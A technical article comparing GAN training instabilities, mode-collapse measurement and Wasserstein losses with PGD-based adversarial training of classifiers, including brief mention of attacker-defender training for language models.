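# Stabilizing GAN training, and which of the fixes carried over to adversarial robustness

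## Two adversarial games and how they differ

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images, and the discriminator scores samples as real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and within four years it had become one of the dominant ways to produce realistic images. But training often broke down. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers developed practical fixes for this instability, including new loss functions, penalties on the discriminator's gradient and limits on the size of its weights.

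Over the same years, other researchers studied a different contest, between an image classifier and an attacker. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly may mislabel an adversarial example, a photograph that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to label the altered photographs correctly. Developers of language models do something similar with hostile prompts. GANs and adversarial training are both min-max problems, in which one side sets its values to minimize a quantity and the other sets its own to maximize it. Because of this shared form, researchers tried many of the GAN fixes on classifiers and language models. Whether a fix should carry over depends on what each side controls and how they take turns.

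### The GAN objective

Write $G(z)$ for the sample that the generator produces from noise $z$, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. The objective of Goodfellow and colleagues is

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real data in one term and over noise in the other. The maximizing side controls the discriminator's weights, and $V$ rises as $D$ approaches 1 on real examples and 0 on generated ones. The minimizing side controls the generator's weights. They enter only the noise term, and $V$ falls when generated samples receive high scores. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

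For a fixed generator whose samples have density $p_g$, the discriminator's best score at each point $x$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Substituting that score into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the generator does best when it reproduces the data distribution exactly. The discriminator can then do no better than answer one half everywhere, and $V$ equals $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes GAN training as the search for a Nash equilibrium like this one, where neither network can improve its result by changing alone.

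Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, under the idealized assumptions that the discriminator attains its optimum after every generator update and that the updates change the density $p_g$ directly. Real training updates the generator's weights instead. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when both players are neural networks, the objective is neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical min-max guarantees no longer apply. Practitioners also don't train the discriminator to its optimum after every generator update, because that would take too much computation and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator step with one generator step, and relied on the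 generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its optimum.

### The adversarial training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $y$ for the correct label of the input $x$, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the classifier's output gets further from the label. The attacker chooses $\delta$, the change to the input. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Mądry and colleagues used the max-norm, which lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color images in ten classes, their budget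 was 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The maximum is inside the average, so every example has its own worst $\delta$.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

With the weights held fixed, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Each pixel moves by the step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns any pixel that has changed by more than the budget $\varepsilon$ to the limit. For example, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 and a budget of 8 can go no higher than 108. If the attack has brought it to 107 and the gradient is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 109 and the projection returns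 it to 108.

The step uses only the gradient's sign because the direction of steepest ascent depends on the norm, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) explains. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the loss rises fastest, to a first approximation, if every pixel moves the full distance. For each training image, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget, took seven steps of size 2, and trained the network on the resulting images as if they were ordinary data. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

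Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labeled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. Reports of robust accuracy have to name the attack, because a weak one can make a model look much more robust than it is. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same architecture on a one-step attack, it scored 95.1% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD. Any single attack may miss a perturbation that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy in the worst case. Researchers therefore now usually report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks used as the standard test.

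### A lasting opponent and a fresh one

In a GAN the discriminator is the inner, maximizing player, whereas in adversarial training the classifier is the outer player and the attacker does the maximizing. The GAN's inner problem is much larger. Its maximum is over all the weights of a network, and finding it would take a complete training run for every generator step. The attacker searches only a small box around one image, and a handful of gradient steps gets most of the way to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Some isolated perturbation might still do much more damage, but gradient methods did not find one.

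Another difference is that the discriminator keeps its weights from one round to the next, while the PGD attacker starts each search afresh against the current classifier. The discriminator's weights therefore reflect earlier versions of the generator as well as the current one.

A simple example is the game with payoff $x\delta$, used in Cevher's lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, which treats both problems with a single template. The minimizer picks $x$, and the maximizer picks $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. If both players update their previous values with small gradient steps, $\delta$ lags behind $x$ and the pair circles the solution at zero, much as the simplest GANs do. If the maximizer instead searches afresh each time, it picks $1$ when $x$ is positive and $-1$ when $x$ is negative, so the payoff becomes $|x|$. The minimizer then has an ordinary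 minimization problem, and $x$ moves toward zero until it oscillates over a range no wider than its step size.

### Danskin's theorem

For a classifier, the result that turns an inner search into a training signal is a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one example and $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ the worst-case loss. The theorem requires that the set $S$ of allowed perturbations be compact (for a perturbation budget, closed and bounded), that $g$ be differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that the gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ be continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then $\varphi$ has a rate of change in every direction $h$, namely

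$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation $\delta^*$, the gradient of the worst-case loss is simply $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. In practical terms, the developer finds the worst perturbation, freezes it, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered example. How the worst perturbation would itself shift as the weights change drops out of the calculation.

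Deep classifiers do not quite meet the conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that ReLU units and max-pooling make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and that PGD finds only local maxima. They expected little harm from either, and in their experiments the loss on adversarial examples did fall steadily during training. But a corollary they derived, that any nonzero gradient at a maximizer gives a direction of descent, is false. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step along that direction raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

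Danskin's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations both give the maximum loss, with weight gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. A step along $-g_1$ reduces the loss on the first perturbation but changes the loss on the second at the rate $-g_1\cdot g_2$. If $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, that rate is positive and the maximum goes up. In the game $x\delta$ this occurs at $x=0$, where every $\delta$ gives the same loss.

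Ties or near-ties between maxima seem to be common in practice. The local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found had nearly equal losses but lay at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. So the experiment that made PGD look trustworthy as an attack also casts doubt on the uniqueness that the simple gradient formula needs. Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch). Plain PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and they report that current theory cannot explain why. The usable descent direction is therefore mostly an empirical regularity, though a reliable one. GAN training has no counterpart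 to it, and Cevher remarks that one cannot solve a GAN using Danskin's theorem.

### Departures from the zero-sum form

In practice, neither game is as strictly zero-sum as its formula. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$, which keeps the same fixed point but gives much stronger gradients early on. For classifiers, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue for giving the attacker and defender different objectives. The defender minimizes a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering this bound limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may not increase the error. Their attacker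 instead maximizes the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score.

With language models, the opponent can itself be a model that learns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other in a non-zero-sum game. The attacker's weights persist from round to round, its best response comes from training, and its options are not confined to a small region. The game is therefore like GAN training in every respect that matters for convergence.

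### What the comparison predicts

If cycling arises because two learners each respond to the other's past position, fixes that damp it should matter less for a classifier under PGD training, where the attack is computed afresh, than for a GAN. They should matter more again when the attacker is itself a model in training. Even with a fresh attack, cycling is still possible. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, proves that adversarial training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. In the procedure it studies, the defender refits its model completely to the last perturbation before the attacker searches again. When a feature is weak enough for the attacker to push its average across the decision boundary, the defender flips the sign of that feature's weight, the attacker pushes the other way, and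 the cycle repeats indefinitely. On synthetic data, the resulting model had perfect ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Putting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimizing that loss directly produced a robust model. Usual practice is closer to this direct method because it renews the attack at every small weight update.

In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace cycling to a different source, the training examples themselves. They prove that examples in different batches can pull the weights in ways that make gradient descent cycle, and they report better accuracy and robustness when those examples are put in the same batch. A GAN fix aimed at the contest between two networks would not obviously address this kind of cycling.

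The case for smoothness rests on something the games share. In both, the opponent works through the scoring network's gradient with respect to its input. PGD follows that gradient directly, and the generator's weight update is the same kind of gradient passed back through the generator. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Formally it is the smallest $K$ for which

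$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small $K$ caps the push that a discriminator can give to a generated sample. For a classifier it limits what the attacker can achieve: if the correct class leads the runner-up by $m$, and that lead has Lipschitz constant $K$, no perturbation smaller than $m/K$ can overturn the answer. Fixes that make a network smooth in its input should therefore matter in both games.

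Smoothness constraints need not help GANs and classifiers equally, or at the same strength. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) notes that once the generator matches the data, the discriminator's input gradient should be zero, since any remaining slope pushes the generator off target. A classifier that flat would be useless because it couldn't tell the classes apart. Developers also usually discard the discriminator after training, so it only has to be smooth during training, around real and generated samples. A classifier has to stay smooth in use, around new inputs and against attacks that training never included.

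A fix may also serve a different purpose after it is transferred. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) applied a smoothness constraint from GAN discriminators to adversarially trained classifiers to reduce overfitting. A gain in robust accuracy from such a transfer would support the prediction about smoothness, but it would not show that the classifier had the instability the fix was designed for.

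## How GAN training fails and how mode collapse is measured

GAN training fails in three main ways, all of which Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observed in practice in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*. The generator and discriminator may keep circling the solution without settling. The discriminator may become so accurate that its gradient no longer helps the generator. And the generator may produce only a small part of the variety in the data, which is called mode collapse. These failures often occur together, but a fix or measurement that works for one may not work for the others.

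### Cycling in the Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues studied cycling in a GAN with only two parameters, which they named the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number, $\theta$. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x)=\psi x$, so its only parameter is the slope $\psi$. The objective is

$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0)$$

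where $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN loss. The generator minimizes $L$ and the discriminator maximizes it. (In this formula a high score marks a sample as generated, the reverse of the convention for $D$ in the original objective.) The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator outputs the real value and the discriminator is flat.

If both players take infinitely small gradient steps, their parameters change at the rates

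$$\dot\theta=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

The squared distance from equilibrium, $\theta^2+\psi^2$, then changes at the rate $2\theta\dot\theta+2\psi\dot\psi$, which is exactly zero. The pair moves in a circle forever. Linearizing the two equations at the equilibrium gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues $\pm i f'(0)$. The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether the distance shrinks or grows, and the imaginary part sets the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so there is rotation and nothing else.

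Real training takes steps of finite size, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside it. When both players update simultaneously with step size $h$, each step near the equilibrium multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$. For the original loss $f'(0)=1/2$, so a step size of 0.1 gives a factor of $\sqrt{1.0025}$, or about 1.00125. After 1,000 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium about eight times and are $1.0025^{500}\approx 3.5$ times as far from it as when they started. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it. If the players take turns instead, they stay on a stable cycle for ordinary step sizes. Mescheder and colleagues also tried giving the two players different learning rates, which did not help. The non-saturating generator loss makes the continuous version converge, but extremely slowly.

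This happens because nothing flattens the discriminator. When $\theta$ reaches 0, the gradient for $\psi$ is also 0, so the discriminator keeps its slope and pushes the generator past the target. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with images if the real ones lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible pixel values, because nothing then flattens the discriminator's slope in directions that lead off the surface. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that GANs converge near the equilibrium when the data spread through the whole space, but natural images probably don't. Gradient penalties work on the Dirac-GAN because they push the discriminator's slope toward 0.

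### A discriminator that is too good

Low-dimensional surfaces also cause the second kind of failure. The outputs of a generator with 100 noise inputs form a set of at most 100 dimensions, whereas a color image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 values. If the real images also lie on a low-dimensional surface, the two surfaces will almost certainly overlap only in a negligible part of either. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that there is then a perfect discriminator, which outputs 1 for real samples and 0 for generated ones and is constant around almost every sample of both kinds. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are, so small improvements to the generator don't reduce it.

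A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If the two differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in value and slope combined, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ limits how strongly the samples respond to the generator's weights. This bound approaches zero as the discriminator improves.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested the prediction on DCGAN, a convolutional GAN design from 2015 that many later experiments use as a baseline. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps. Under the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, the gradient grew rapidly and became noisier,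 and updates using it made the samples worse.

The difference matters because GAN code normally uses the non-saturating loss. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, object that the vanishing-gradient argument applies only to the original loss. They placed the real data on one line and the generator's initial output on a parallel line, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient. The non-saturating GAN still moved its samples onto the data, although the fit got worse as the number of dimensions increased. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no vanishing gradient, but 100 gave worse results than one, five or ten. An overtrained discriminator therefore does cause problems in practice, but more often because its gradients are erratic than because they are zero.

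Erratic gradients can cause mode collapse. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) reports that collapses tend to take only about a dozen minibatches (the small groups of examples used for single updates). They commonly began when the discriminator overshot and its gradients became too large, and the signals in both networks then grew.

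### Repeated outputs and missing modes

A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as all the pictures of one digit. The term "mode collapse" can mean that a generator misses modes or that it repeats itself. A generator trained on ten digits might draw many varieties of the digit 1 and nothing else, so that it misses nine modes but hardly repeats itself. Another might draw all ten digits but always the same picture of each. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers seldom distinguish between missing modes and mapping very different noise inputs to the same image, although either can happen alone. An attacker language model that keeps writing one successful prompt has the repetition problem.

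Part of the explanation is that each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. The generator then does best by putting every sample at the single point with the highest score, so Metz and colleagues describe each generator step as a partial collapse. The discriminator next lowers its score at that point, and the generator moves elsewhere. When Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring, its output moved around the ring from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time, so cycling and mode collapse were the same event in this case.

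Missing modes can also persist without cycling. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) traced this to the discriminator's single decision boundary. As Huang and colleagues summarize the argument, the usual loss only trains the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones. If one boundary separates them, the generator can improve its loss by moving all its samples just past that boundary, even if they all end up beside the same real example.

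Sun and colleagues considered the smallest case, with two real points and two generated points. For every arrangement, they calculated the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator. They did this with the original loss, halved so that its minimum is $-\log 2$, and with a paired loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

| Position of the two generated points | Original loss | Paired loss |
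|---|---|---|
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

If both generated points sit on the same real point, one of them has to cross to the other real point to reach the solution. Leaving raises the original loss from −0.477 to −0.347, so gradient descent does not move the point away. The paired loss stays at −0.347 during the crossing and drops when the point arrives.

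With $n$ distinct real points, the original loss has $n^n-n!$ of these bad local minima, one for each way to place every generated point on a real one so that at least two coincide. For ten points that is almost ten billion. The paired loss has none, because from any arrangement some path leads to the solution without the loss rising. These proofs assume very powerful networks, and the existence of a path doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will follow it. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the paired loss can still fail to converge without regularization.

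Sun and colleagues observed this trap when they trained small networks on two clusters, at 0 and 4. Under the original loss, the samples gathered at 0, and the discriminator gave scores near 1/3 there and 1 at the empty cluster, as the theory predicts for a collapsed generator. Networks trained with the paired loss escaped the collapse about three times as fast. Wider networks also escaped sooner, which may be why large GANs collapse less than the number of bad minima suggests. On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights over training steps, a remedy for cycling, improved results with both losses and left the gap between them roughly unchanged. This supports treating cycling and missing modes as separate problems.

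### Counting modes on Stacked MNIST

On ordinary photographs nobody knows how many modes there are. Researchers therefore built a dataset with a known number from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each Stacked MNIST image combines three randomly chosen digits, one in each color channel, which gives $10\times10\times10=1{,}000$ possible triples. The test has four steps:

1. Train the GAN on the stacked images.
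2. Generate a large sample. Metz and colleagues used 25,600 images.
3. Run a pretrained digit classifier on each channel to find which triple every image shows.
4. Count the triples that appear at least once, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their frequencies and a uniform distribution.

The divergence is $\sum_k q_k\log(1000\,q_k)$, where $q_k$ is the share of generated images that show triple $k$. It is 0 when all 1000 triples are equally common and $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ when every image shows the same triple.

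The count alone is lenient, because a triple that the generator produces at a tenth of its proper rate still appears 2.56 times on average in 25,600 images and is therefore counted about 92% of the time. The KL divergence also reflects this imbalance. *VEEGAN* (2017), which introduced another method against mode collapse, reported that a DCGAN produced 99 triples with a divergence of 3.40, a result that Lin and colleagues reproduce. An even spread over 99 triples would give only 2.31, so most of that generator's output must have come from a small part of the 99.

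Neither number detects repetition within a mode, so a generator that memorized one image per triple would get a perfect result on both. The classifier also assigns a digit to every channel, even one that contains a smudge, which can inflate the count. And the test is easy for large networks. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 triples with no special remedy, so they used small ones.

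### The birthday-paradox test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) proposes a test that makes repetition easier to find, based on the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. If a generator can produce only $N$ distinct images, a batch can be much smaller than $N$ and still probably contain a duplicate. The researcher generates a batch of $s$ images, has a program select the 20 most similar pairs, and checks those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. The researcher repeats this with different values of $s$ until about half of the batches contain a near-duplicate.

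If all $N$ images are equally likely, the chance of a duplicate is roughly

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

Arora and Zhang estimate $N$ as $s^2$, rounding up from the $N\approx 0.72\,s^2$ that the formula gives for a 50% chance of a duplicate. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, DCGAN reached 50% with batches of about 400. That implies fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, or about 115,000 with the factor of 0.72, which is less variety than in the training set. ALI, a GAN with an additional network that maps images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the necessary batch ranged from 50 images for cars and frogs to 500 for several other classes. The estimate for cars is 2,500, although the dataset has 6,000 pictures of them. The duplicated images did not closely resemble any training image, so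 the generators had not just memorized their data.

Arora and Zhang also found that the estimated variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. This fits an earlier theoretical result that a discriminator of limited size can fail to tell a varied distribution from one with relatively few images. They describe the experiment as crude because they changed only the network's width.

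The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network to flag similar pairs and found duplicates in more than half of its batches of 250, which implies about 60,000 distinct images. That figure isn't comparable with Arora and Zhang's because CelebA shows only about 11,000 people, so even a batch of 250 real photographs would very likely include two of the same person.

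Uneven output can also make the test misleading. If a single image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 contains it at least twice about 61% of the time, however varied the rest is. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is a failure of training. A more serious problem is that the test cannot detect missing modes. A generator that never produces images of men passes if its images of women are varied enough. The test also needs sharp images, because people can't reliably judge whether two blurred faces match.

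### FID, precision and recall

Papers on GANs usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, a researcher passes real and generated images through Inception, a pretrained image classifier, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features then summarize each set, and the distance between the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$) is

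$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. Missing modes often raise FID, because they shift the mean or shrink the covariance, but not always. Suppose FID used only one feature, which followed a standard normal distribution in real images. A generator that produced only the values 1 and −1, equally often, would have the same mean of 0 and variance of 1, so its FID would be zero despite an almost total collapse. With 2,048 features, 4,096 suitably placed points could match every mean and covariance. Real generators are unlikely to collapse in exactly this way, but a low FID still doesn't prove that their output is varied.

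In practice the larger problem is that FID combines image quality and variety in one number. A generator with sharp images and several missing modes can get the same FID as one with blurry images and full coverage. Looking at samples won't show which modes are missing. Metz and colleagues note that dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator concentrates its capacity on fewer, more typical images.

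Precision and recall measure image quality and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like plausible real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could plausibly have produced. Researchers commonly estimate both using the features of a pretrained network. In that feature space, they draw a sphere around each real image that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbor, often with $k=3$. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that draws eight of ten equally common digits perfectly should get a precision near 100% and a recall near 80%.

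These measures ignore proportions, so a mode that the generator produces far too rarely may still count as covered. Outliers also distort them, because an unusual real image has distant neighbors and therefore a large sphere, and poor generated images inside that sphere can count as plausible. Like FID, the measures depend on pretrained features, so variation that the features don't capture has no effect on the result.

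### Gradient norms on real and generated data

Researchers can also monitor the discriminator's input gradient to see whether training is about to fail. At regular intervals, they take one batch of real images and one of generated images, backpropagate the discriminator's score to the pixels, and record the average squared size of the gradient for each batch. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the gradient on generated samples exploded in every run that diverged. They also cite a finding by Fang and colleagues that the gap between the two averages grows when the discriminator begins to overfit.

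A small gradient is harder to interpret, because the discriminator is flat at equilibrium, where it cannot tell real images from generated ones, but Arjovsky and Bottou's perfect discriminator is also flat around its samples. The discriminator's accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since it is 50% at equilibrium and 100% when the discriminator is perfect. Gradient norms give little information about the variety of the generated samples, however. Huang and colleagues used the usual loss to train a GAN that was stable and had similar gradients on real and generated data, but it still missed modes.

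### Early remedies aimed at diversity

The first widely known remedy for mode collapse let the discriminator compare samples. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, reasoned that a discriminator that judges each image alone can't tell the generator to make its images less alike. All the samples receive similar gradients and move toward the same point. Once they coincide, gradient descent cannot separate them again. Their method, minibatch discrimination, multiplies the features of image $x_i$ by a learned tensor to get a matrix $M_i$, and compares the rows of that matrix with those of every other image in the batch:

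$$o(x_i)_b=\sum_j \exp\left(-\|M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\|_1\right)$$

The sum is large when many images in the batch are similar to $x_i$. The discriminator receives these sums as additional features, so it can easily reject a batch of near-identical images.

Metz and colleagues instead changed what the generator optimizes. An unrolled GAN simulates $K$ future discriminator updates and computes the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator. Backpropagation runs through those simulated updates, so the generator's gradient includes how a change in the generator would affect the discriminator. Moving every sample to one point then reduces the loss less, because the loss reflects the lower score that the discriminator will soon give that point. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average number of Stacked MNIST triples generated rose from 30.6 without unrolling to 236.4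 with five steps and 327.2 with ten. On CIFAR-10, the images looked equally good with and without unrolling. But when Metz and colleagues searched for the noise input that best reproduced each of a set of training images, the model with ten steps gave the closest match for 61% of them, and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%. The drawback is that computation grows in proportion to $K$.

PacGAN is simpler. The discriminator receives $m$ images at once, all real or all generated, and gives them a single score. Only its input layer has to grow. This packing penalizes missing modes more than moderate imbalance. Suppose the real data contains ten equally common digits. One generator draws only eight of them, equally often, while another draws five digits with probability 0.06 each and the other five with probability 0.14 each. Given one image at a time, the best possible discriminator is right 60%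 of the time against either generator. Given pairs, it is right 68% of the time against the generator with missing digits but only 62% against the uneven one.

Lin and colleagues compared the three remedies on Stacked MNIST in three set-ups, one from *VEEGAN* and two from Metz and colleagues. They ran every method except unrolled GAN, for which they copied the published counts. The last two columns show unrolling with ten steps.

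| Method | *VEEGAN* set-up | Discriminator a quarter of generator's size | Discriminator half of generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, no remedy | 78.9 | 78.5 | 487.7 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 24.5 | 264.1 | 837.1 |
| Unrolled GAN | 48.7 | 327.2 | 817.4 |
| PacGAN, two images | 1,000 | 484.5 | 840.7 |
| PacGAN, four images | 1,000 | 667.4 | 820.2 |

PacGAN clearly did best in the first two set-ups, but with the larger discriminator the remedies were about equal. The counts for unrolled GAN range from 48.7 to 817.4, so a mode count is hard to interpret without the network sizes and training schedule. Minibatch discrimination was especially erratic and did worse than no remedy in the *VEEGAN* set-up. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it increased the discriminator from 4.3 million parameters to 48 million. They also ran the birthday-paradox test on CelebA with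 batches of 1,024. With their smallest discriminator, DCGAN produced a duplicate in every batch, and packing two images reduced the share of batches with duplicates to a third.

Karras and colleagues simplified minibatch discrimination into the version that lasted longest. They calculate the standard deviation of each discriminator feature across the batch, average the results into a single number, and give that number to the discriminator as an extra feature. The method has no learned parameters, and NVIDIA used it in its StyleGAN series of image generators. It improved results on Stacked MNIST only slightly, from 857 to 881 triples. Huang and colleagues later removed it from their design because a paired loss with gradient penalties made it unnecessary.

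## Wasserstein losses in GANs and in classifiers

The Wasserstein-1 distance can provide a gradient where the Jensen–Shannon divergence has none because real and generated samples don't overlap. In the Dirac-GAN, every real example is at 0 and every generated one is at $\theta$. The divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than 0, whereas the Wasserstein-1 distance is $|\theta|$, so following its gradient downhill moves the generated examples toward the real ones. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) made this argument in *Wasserstein GAN* with two parallel line segments, for which the values are the same, and based a new GAN loss on the Wasserstein-1 distance.

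### The transport distance and its dual

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|$$

Each $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution that specifies how much mass moves from each $x$ to each $y$. When two sets have the same number of points, the best plan is a one-to-one pairing. Suppose the real points are 0 and 4 and the generated points are 1 and 6. Pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 6 gives an average distance of 1.5, while the other pairing gives 4.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.5.

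If both generated points sit at 0, the Wasserstein distance is 2, and moving one point by $t$ toward 4 lowers it to $2-t/2$. There is no barrier here like the one Sun and colleagues found around collapsed generators under the original loss. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that if the generator's output changes continuously with its weights, so does the Wasserstein distance, which is not true of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

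Nobody can search all transport plans between distributions of images. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives an equivalent problem, the dual:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

Here $f$ gives every sample a score, and $\|f\|_L\le1$ means that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Since $f(x)-f(y)$ cannot exceed $\|x-y\|$, the gap between the average scores cannot exceed the cost of any plan. This is one half of the theorem. The other half is that the best $f$ reaches the cost of the best plan. For points at 0 and $\theta>0$, the function $f(x)=-x$ gives a gap of $\theta$. Without the constraint, $f(x)=-1000x$ would give a gap of $1000\,\theta$, and the gap would have no maximum.

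### The WGAN algorithm and weight clipping

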